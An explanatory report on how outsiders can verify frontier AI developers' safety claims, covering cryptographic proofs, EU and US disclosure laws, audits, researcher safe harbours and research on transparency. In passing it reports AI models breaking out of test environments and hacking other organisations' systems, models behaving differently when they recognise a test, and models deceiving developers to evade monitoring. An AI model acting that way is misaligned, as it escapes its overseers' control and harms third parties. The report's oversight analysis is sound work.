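At FlashProve's cost, proving one reply in 1,000 would add only about 7% to 9% to the company's computing bill. The company would have to record its replies before learning which ones the inspector wanted. Rounding would sometimes cause an honest company to fail, so the inspector would have to judge the number of failures instead of treating a single one as cheating.

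Even if the deployed model is identical to the one tested, the results may not show how it behaves in use, because a model can act differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen sold the same diesel cars that passed emissions tests, but their software detected the tests and fully controlled emissions only during them.

### Proofs about training data

A developer could use similar methods to answer the novelist who asks whether her book was in the training data. Suppachan Waiwitlikhit and colleagues showed how in 2024 with a system called ZkAudit. The developer publishes commitments to its dataset and its model's weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. It can then answer a question about the data, such as whether a certain picture is in it, and prove that the answer is correct without revealing anything else.

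They did this for image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are tiny compared with a leading language model. FlashProve's proofs for a model's replies cost at least 72 times as much as producing the replies. If the same ratio held for training, the proof for a $100 million run would cost over $7 billion.

Spot checks take much less computation. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud (2023) proposed that the developer give a checker its data, its code and copies of the model saved during training. The checker repeats some stretches of the training to see whether each saved copy leads to the next. It can also test whether a copy performs unusually well on the data it was supposedly just trained on, since models briefly do better on recent training data. The developer must show the checker nearly everything, unless the check takes place in an enclave.

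Spot checks can also miss small additions. If a developer falsified 10 of 1,000 stretches of training and the checker repeated 50 at random, the checker would have about a 40% chance of catching at least one. The unchecked stretches could include a modest batch of pirated books or virology papers. Even a perfect proof of which texts went into a model would not show whether the developer had a licence for them.

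### What a valid proof leaves open

An enclave's signature on a score doesn't show whether the test was hard enough to be informative. OpenAI's o3 and o1 got identical scores on the easier virology test, and cryptographic proof of those scores would not have made them more informative. Secret questions make this problem worse because outsiders can't judge the test. An auditor could publish a hash of its questions at the start and the questions themselves once it retires the test, so that others could judge them later.

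A company could also test many versions of a model and release a genuine proof only for the one that happened to score best. An enclave that automatically logged every run would expose this, and if the test questions were secret, the company couldn't try them on its models elsewhere first. But the log would not cover models that the company never submitted, including those it uses only internally.

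Some of the most important claims also depend on judgement. Anthropic could in principle have proved that the figures it redacted from METR's November report give an acceleration of 1.9, but not that those were the right figures to use. A proof also can't show that a set of files is complete. A proof run on the files in Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents could have correctly certified that those files showed three incidents, even though there had been four in total.

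## What the law makes companies reveal, and whom it lets look

A law can make a company hand over a file it would rather keep, which a cryptographic proof can't do. The European Union and several American states now require developers of the most capable models to document how they manage the worst dangers, publish part of that documentation, and report certain accidents. The more revealing documents mostly go to a government office, and only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit.

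### Europe's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, secure the weights, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

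The Act covers all this in a few sentences. Outside experts drafted a code of practice with the details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is optional, but companies that sign can point to the code as evidence that they comply with the Act. Others have to show the AI Office that they comply in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

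A signatory sends the AI Office its framework for managing risk and a report on each new model, which includes test results and the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The company publishes only summaries, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test these models. A company can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a good deal because there are so few qualified evaluators, and a company that offers a short test on poor terms may truthfully report that nobody took the job.

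The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through the company's interface or by deeper technical means, including source code. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A company that refuses access or gives misleading answers can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover, the same maximum as for breaking the training-data rules. No American state law gives a regulator a comparable power to test models. But the Commission has to protect trade secrets, so the public might learn very little even from an inspection that taught the AI Office a lot.

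### Three American laws from one template

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on January 1, 2027, and an Illinois law takes effect in stages from that date. All three apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, ten times the European threshold, and put the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

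These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then follow it. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do both in a system card.

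| Regime | What companies disclose | Who receives it | Who checks it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Risk framework, a report on each model, serious incidents | The AI Office; the public gets summaries | The AI Office and experts it appoints; evaluators the company brings in | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Risk framework and release reports; summaries of risks from internal use; critical incidents | The public gets the first two, the Office of Emergency Services the rest | No required outside check; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
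| New York, RAISE Act | The same, plus a statement of who owns the company | The public, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The office reviews incident reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | The same as New York, plus a yearly audit report | The public and the state get a redacted audit report | An auditor the company hires; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
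| White House accord | Results of internal and outside audits | A committee of the company's own board | An internal team and an outside auditor | None |

The laws hold companies to their own frameworks but leave the content largely up to them, which gives companies a reason to word their commitments loosely. According to an analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods.

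New York started with a tougher law. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the final version in March. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protection included in earlier drafts. But the new office can write further rules. These could add reporting duties, such as supplying certain information after an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). How much the state learns from companies may depend more on those rules than on the Act.

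State fines are tiny relative to a large developer's revenue. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could face a European fine of up to $1.5 billion, which is 500 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. New York's maximum for a first violation would be 0.002% of that revenue. A lawsuit by the attorney general could still hurt the company by bringing bad publicity and forcing it to disclose documents in court.

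All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Anthropic's mistaken first account of its cybersecurity incidents would probably qualify. This exemption is sensible because a company that risked a fine for every honest error would say less. But it also means that the law can't ensure a company's statements are accurate, even though it can punish lies.

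Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must keep the original for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of material they removed and why. New York does not require any outsider to compare the published version with the original.

### Which accidents a company must report

California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", while New York and Illinois give it 72 hours. If people are in imminent danger, the deadline is 24 hours. The New York and Illinois laws use the same four categories:

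- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The incidents of 2026 may well not count. When models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, neither company reported any deaths or injuries, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. The remaining category, the fourth, requires a model to deceive its own developer, and a model that hacks another organisation while its developer isn't looking may not have deceived anyone. A company could therefore conclude in good faith that such a law didn't require it to report some of the year's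 most alarming accidents.

The European code covers more types of incident. It gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Even when a company reports an incident, outsiders may never see the details. California's law exempts incident reports from the state's public records act, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), and New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. Officials will publish yearly summaries without company names, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Companies will describe weaknesses more frankly if attackers can't request the reports, but researchers can't learn much from anonymous totals.

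The states require large developers to send officials a summary, about every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers rarely published this information before. A regulator who reads these summaries could at least notice that a company is running a model much more capable than any it sells. However, the company writes the summary itself, and the duty applies only if an assessment exists.

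### States that require audits, or prepare for them

An early draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028.

The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can insist that the auditor read the material on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

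These terms are better than those of most voluntary audits, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. The auditor also checks whether the company complies with the law's section on frameworks and disclosure, not whether its models are safe. A company that fully followed a weak framework could get a clean report.

The state doesn't automatically see the full report either. The company has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask for the report, the company may still redact it. The Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, though it's unclear from the text how the state would get one. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, received the auditor's own report.

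Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) complain in a *Chicago Tribune* column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, that the state's audit law "describes a profession that does not exist". Virginia and California are trying to create that profession, through laws described in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on some of the bills. Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to study how to license independent verifiers, so legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027. California's SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

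A register would help the public identify auditors, but its effect depends on how the state defines an audit. A broad definition could cover a university team that tests a chatbot for bias, while a narrow one might let a company hire an unregistered "evaluator" for the same work.

### Washington's alternative

State laws matter so much because Congress has not passed a comparable law. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would go further than anything the states have adopted. It would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Officials could ask for code, training data and weights, and a company that released a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

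Much of the federal effort has instead gone into stopping states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later, as the National Law Review notes. Capitol News Illinois reports that Illinois legislators kept pursuing AI legislation despite threats that could include the loss of federal broadband money.

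The companies generally dislike having to follow fifty different laws, but Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Illinois bill. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Three nearly identical laws are cheap to comply with, and they make a stricter and quite different federal law less likely. New York and Illinois will accept compliance with certain federal standards if Congress or an agency ever writes them, though Illinois requires those standards to include equivalent audits.

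On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Developers of advanced models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks other systems.
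2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company acts on them.

This structure is sensible, and its fourth layer addresses who has to act on bad findings, which the Forum's letter on embedding evaluators left open. But the accord sets no standards for auditors and no penalties. A company could keep its word by hiring a lenient auditor and sending the report to its own board. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves.

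Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text mentions possible future laws or regulations. The companies' public promise could also matter legally. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has long treated broken promises in privacy policies as deceptive, and it could try the same argument if a company broke a promise about audits.

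### What regulators have demanded so far

The FTC is already using that general power against AI developers. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic responded that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

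A subpoena can reach documents that no disclosure law lists, including emails and drafts, and officials can compare them with the company's public statements. But the FTC has to look for unfairness or deception, and a company that never promised to contain its test models is harder to accuse of deceiving anyone about them.

The EU's AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in October for more information about the incidents in which their models reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). Both companies replied. On December 6, Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) that the Commission was still studying the answers and could open formal investigations that month. The public may have to wait for a formal decision to learn what the companies told the Commission.

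Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers accidental escapes from closed test environments. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The provision on real-world testing is meant for deliberate trials, so an accidental escape fits neither description well. The answer may also depend on whether a company was already selling the model.

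If the companies won this argument, Europe's rules would have a large gap, since some of the worst known incidents happened during testing. The Commission can reply that a developer of a model with systemic risk must assess dangers throughout the model's life, so an escape during testing is evidence about a product it later sells. This reading seems to fit the law's purpose better, though it would not cover a model the company never releases.

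### Testing a model without a contract

All these arrangements involve a regulator, or an auditor whom the company has agreed to admit. A university researcher or journalist usually has an ordinary customer account and must accept the company's terms of service. These terms typically forbid users from bypassing safeguards, which someone testing the safeguards needs to do.

Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues reviewed seven leading developers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which Stanford HAI summarises in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). They found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Companies could sue people who tested their models or suspend their accounts. Several of the companies had promised the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but they mostly rewarded reports of conventional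 security flaws.

The film illustrator Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of frames from films. Midjourney banned his account, then two more that he opened to continue testing. He and the scientist Gary Marcus published the findings in January 2024.

Bans are a particular problem for anyone looking for rare failures. Suppose that each hostile-looking query has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a suspension. The chance that an account survives n queries is

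0.999ⁿ

which is about 37% after 1,000 queries and 5% after 3,000. Researchers who value their accounts will choose milder questions, or stop long before the 30,000 or so queries needed to catch a one-in-10,000 failure.

The legal risks are harder to estimate. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) lists claims researchers could face for breach of contract, copyright infringement and circumventing technical controls. A Supreme Court ruling in 2021 narrowed the main US law against hacking, but it did not end researchers' fears. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI safety research from the ban on circumventing digital locks, partly because it thought the researchers' real obstacle was the companies' control over accounts. It had a point, since an exemption would not have restored suspended accounts.

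Longpre and his colleagues therefore proposed two safe harbours for people who do research in good faith and follow a company's rules for reporting flaws. The legal one is a promise by the company not to sue them, and the technical one adds a promise not to suspend their accounts. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter supporting the proposal.

Developers can fairly object that a researcher's attempt to get instructions for a weapon looks like an attacker's, and that attackers would claim to be researchers. Under the proposal, universities or another trusted body could address this by vetting applicants in advance, and someone outside the company could hear appeals from people who lose their accounts. The legal safe harbour carries much less risk, because a company can promise not to sue and still block a dangerous request.

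### What companies have adopted since

Companies have so far protected mainly the outsiders they select. OpenAI and Anthropic pay people who find ways past their biological safeguards, but participants have had to apply or wait for an invitation and accept confidentiality terms. Google's reward programme for AI flaws, launched in October 2025, excludes attempts to make a model produce forbidden content and directs people to report these through the feedback button. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt.

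The European code contains the most detailed promise. Signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with few safeguards, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically for what they find or publish. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public. The company can usually delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This is close to what Longpre and his colleagues asked for, though the company still decides which applicants qualify, and the promise does not cover a journalist who tests a chatbot without asking first.

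A researcher who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to report it. In 2023 a team found that a simple trick made ChatGPT reproduce pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. This worked because they knew whom to contact and because security researchers customarily set such deadlines.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, which would include the model version, the steps to reproduce the flaw and its likely effects. A shared centre would pass each report to every company affected. A flaw in one company's model often affects its competitors' models too, because developers use similar methods and data. At present, a researcher who reports a flaw to one company may leave the others exposed until the finding becomes public.

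### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

European law gives some researchers a right to company data even if the company objects to their questions. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and will publish the results free of charge. The regulator can then order the company to provide data for studying "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health. The rules that made this procedure usable took effect in October 2025.

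A separate paragraph entitles a wider group, including researchers at nonprofits, to data that is already public on the platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of access.

The Act regulates platforms, so it covers AI only where a platform uses it. Researchers could request data on the answers that Google places above its search results, or on the chatbot Grok as it operates on X, including how the company tested a feature before launch. The Act does not cover a model that a company sells only to software developers. ChatGPT is a less clear case. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for its search feature, and the Commission began considering whether to treat it as a very large search engine.

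Even then, Article 40 would provide data about effects on users, such as how often the product gives a certain kind of answer. It would not obviously entitle anyone to model weights or to versions without safeguards, and a company can ask the regulator to amend a request that threatens its trade secrets or security. Journalists mostly can't use the vetted procedure unless they also belong to a research organisation. Still, under Article 40 a public official decides who gets access, which happens almost nowhere else in AI evaluation.

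### What the law lets employees say

Staff can tell outsiders which documents to ask for, if it is safe for them to speak. California and Illinois bar developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports, and in Illinois they must give the person who made the report monthly updates. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Connecticut has adopted similar rules, and that California lets employees themselves sue over retaliation. The Illinois AI law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, although the state's general whistleblower law still applies.

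New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The special protections are narrow. The Illinois law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who happens to find a problem may not qualify, and neither would the outside contractors who used Anthropic's models without filters. The law also lists who may receive a report: the state agency, the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. California's list is similar.

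Neither list includes outside evaluators. Even if Tomek Korbak's account of his dismissal from OpenAI is right, a conversation with METR would not by itself be a protected report under SB 53. A state that requires audits could easily fix this by adding the auditor to the list. Illinois gives its auditors access to materials but no express right to speak to staff in confidence.

Reporters aren't on the lists either. On the day the companies signed the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Stories like this usually depend on insiders, who take a risk by talking to reporters.

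Europe's rules are broader. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It also protects people who go to the press, if they reported the problem to the authorities first and nobody acted in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports through a secure website. But the directive depends on European countries' employment laws, so it probably gives little protection to staff in San Francisco, where several leading developers have their headquarters.

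## What the public needs in order to debate AI

People who write disclosure laws usually expect someone to use what companies publish. To use it, a parent choosing a chatbot or a legislator deciding whether to restrict one has to find the information, understand it and compare it with something. They also need to have a choice to make. Other industries have decades of experience with how disclosure goes wrong.

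### Targeted transparency

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied 18 "targeted transparency" policies, which make organisations publish particular facts, such as nutrition labels, school report cards and company accounts. The policies are "targeted" because each has a specific aim, as when a government requires calorie counts on menus to reduce obesity. They found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people who were supposed to use it.

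Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, describe an "action cycle" that a successful policy has to complete:

1. A company publishes facts in a standard format.
2. People see the facts and understand them.
3. They choose differently as a result.
4. The company notices and works out why.
5. It improves the product, and not just the published figures.

Suppose one customer in 20 reads a disclosure, half of those understand it, and a fifth of those can easily switch to a rival. Only one customer in 200 will leave, and the company may never notice. But a disclosure can change what a company does even if few people read it. Some chemical companies that were about to publish figures on their toxic pollution cut it before the public or the press had reacted. Journalists and campaign groups can also read disclosures on everyone else's behalf.

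### Restaurant grades and surgeons' report cards

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years before it made them show customers the results. In late 1997, a television report showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and in January 1998 the county began issuing grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores then rose by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue had not depended on its score before the cards, but afterwards restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than those with a B. They also reported that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

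The cards suited the action cycle unusually well because customers saw them while deciding where to eat, the letter grades were easy to understand, and the same scale applied to every restaurant.

The health benefit is much less certain. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, point out that illness in Southern California was already falling after a large salmonella outbreak a few years earlier. By their figures, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 17% after Los Angeles introduced the grades, both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading. In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell relative to central and northern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring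 counties too.

That is possible, but there is still no firm evidence that the grades kept people out of hospital. The finding about inspection scores, which Ho and colleagues did not re-examine, is also weaker as a result. Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to argue that kitchens were cleaner, and without that evidence, inspectors might just have become more lenient. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil run, notes later evidence of grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. The effect on revenue still stands, so the cards at least changed what customers did.

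Nearly 30 places around the world adopted restaurant grades after 2003. Officials or commentators cited the illness figure in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified, though nobody had rechecked it in that time.

Disclosure can do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards with death rates for heart bypass operations. David Dranove and colleagues concluded in 2003 that hospitals had responded by choosing healthier patients, and that patients were worse off on balance. Ho and colleagues list this among the mixed results of disclosure research. For example, a surgeon who loses 1% of 80 low-risk patients and 10% of 20 high-risk ones has an overall death rate of 2.8%. If she turns the high-risk patients away, her rate falls to 1% even though she operates no better. The states adjusted their figures for how sick patients were, but surgeons knew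 more about their patients than the adjustment captured.

If the public judged chatbots by how often they gave a bad answer to a suicidal user, an AI developer could improve its figure by making the model refuse to discuss suicide at all. That might leave the people in most danger with nobody to talk to. A published failure rate therefore needs to come with a second figure for how often the model refuses to help people it should help.

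### Choosing a product and choosing a policy

Few customers will read a system card, let alone compare it with a rival's, so presenting the information better would help. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of San Francisco restaurants, found that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent alert reduced it by a further 9%. A chatbot's sign-up page could show a few facts in the same way.

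For the most serious dangers, though, even a perfect label would not help customers much. Someone who dislikes a company's privacy policy can use another chatbot, but switching would not protect them from a biological weapon. The philosopher O'Neill observes in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002) that people cannot opt out of public harms. They have to act on such dangers as voters, and they need to know whether any company should be building systems that pose them more than they need to know which company does it best.

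The public also needs this information early. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher quoted in Transformer, wants companies to disclose dangerous abilities soon after noticing them, so that the public has longer to prepare. If a company waits to publish its card until the day of release, biosecurity officials learn about a dangerous ability when customers can already buy access to it.

Weil and colleagues advise governments to consider tools other than disclosure when no agreed measure exists or when a risk is too hard to explain. For example, it makes more sense to ban mercury in food than to label it. Both conditions hold for the worst AI risks. Disclosure can help people decide what the rules for those risks should be, but it is a poor substitute for the rules themselves.

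The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, already gives companies letter grades for their safety practices, and its top grade in July 2025 was a C+. A single grade suits a restaurant better than an AI model, because the restaurant's card sums up one kind of risk, while a model has many unrelated ones. Whoever graded the model would have to decide how much protection against bioweapons makes up for bad advice to teenagers. O'Neill makes the same complaint about school league tables that count exam passes as if every subject were equally hard.

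Short summaries that keep the questions separate seem more promising. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Brooks, Huang and Mace, 2024) proposed brief, plain-language cards for busy policymakers. EvalEval's guide, *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, teaches officials to treat a company's score as a claim and to check who produced it and whether anyone could reproduce it.

### Who has used AI disclosures, and what changed

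Researchers are probably the most thorough readers of the documents, and they often report that the documents are thin. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule examined 412 claims about safety, testing and alignment, taken from 68 model cards and 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford testing project. Only 38.1% of all the claims and 26.3% of the safety claims were well supported.

A little evidence suggests that documentation affects which models people choose. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads then tended to rise, but the link was only moderate, and the people downloading were mostly programmers. Public agencies in the GovAI Coalition, a group of American governments, use standard "AI FactSheets" that sellers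 fill in. Sellers may use these sheets to promote their products rather than to inform buyers, a concern reflected in the title of a study of the sheets, *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026).

Legislators have mostly relied on other people to read what AI companies disclose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the governor, quoted the 2024 Transparency Index to argue that companies were extremely opaque. Their average scores were 34% for training data, 31% for reducing risks and 15% for effects after release. California passed SB 53 a few months later, and the bill's author drew on the report. The low scores thus helped produce a law that requires more disclosure, but only after academics had summarized a great deal of paperwork in a few percentages.

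A missing document can also prompt public criticism. Months after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its model card, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its promises.

The disclosures with the largest effect so far have been about accidents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports of break-ins by their models prompted questions from a member of Congress and from regulators in Washington and Brussels. Readers can understand a break-in without knowing how a benchmark works. No test score has prompted a similar response, though the inquiries may still lead to nothing.

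People who might use disclosures to protect the public have doubts about them. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024), interviewed 19 legal experts and members of civil society groups and showed them documents of the kind that Google, Microsoft and Meta publish. The participants found the documents valuable but feared that companies would show off their most admirable models instead of their riskiest, put ordinary users second, and leave those users responsible for staying safe. They also thought people relied too heavily on transparency to bring about change.

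Experts may also misjudge what readers want. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) examines notices that tell news readers AI helped to write an article. Journalists' instincts about a good notice did not match what readers needed, and 24 of 34 participants wanted the government to regulate such notices. Readers in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) pointed out that short notices can leave out useful details, such as whom to contact about errors. Longer notices can make people trust an article less, which publishers may count as a failure, though it isn't one if the article deserved less trust.

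### Doubts about openness itself

O'Neill argues that transparency ends secrecy but not deception, and that deception does more to destroy trust. A flood of unsorted information confuses people. People who know their words will become public "may massage the truth" or write something too bland to be useful. Anthropic's public statement about how much AI had sped up its research looks like a mild case of massaging the truth, because it was firmer than the private version.

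The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022) that experts who must justify themselves to non-experts will favour reasons that non-experts can understand over better reasons that only experts can. A safety team might then work to improve a simple score and neglect a worrying pattern in its transcripts, because only specialists would see why the pattern mattered.

These are good arguments against relying on publishing everything, but they don't justify letting companies keep their secrets. O'Neill wants claims that people can trace to a source and check, and she wants institutions to account for themselves to people with the time and experience to judge the evidence. Auditors come close to fitting that description. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she added that the evidence a regulator needs may not help the public decide whom to trust. She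 rejected the easy answer of "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters", which is what a company offers when it publishes one positive sentence from a long confidential audit.

Part of her case is weaker. She points out that polls showed trust falling in the same decades that institutions became more accountable, but scandals could have caused both changes. She also argues elsewhere in the lectures that polls are poor evidence of whom people really trust.

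*Seeing without knowing*, by Ananny and Crawford, lists ten limits of transparency as a way to govern algorithms. People who can see inside a system may still not understand it or have any power over it. Exposure achieves little against a company that doesn't mind being shamed. An organisation can hide an important fact by releasing it among thousands of trivial ones. Transparency also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information they need. Ananny and Crawford would rather examine the whole system, including the people, companies and rules that surround the software.

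Ananny and Crawford accept that holding a system to account may require seeing its code, but they object to the idea that seeing it is enough. The gap in Anthropic's biology filters supports their view, because it lay outside the model. An outsider would have needed settings, logs and conversations with staff to find it, so examining a whole system takes more access than examining the model alone.

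*Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) argues that there is no accountability without a critical audience. *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability* (Meehan, 2023) calls for a funded agency, independent audits and heavy fines. Meehan also wants lawmakers to ask the public what it would like to know, which they seldom do. She warns that complicated disclosure rules can favour large firms, because small ones can't afford the paperwork.

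### When a company should keep a secret

Developers give four main reasons for withholding information, and the reasons differ in strength.

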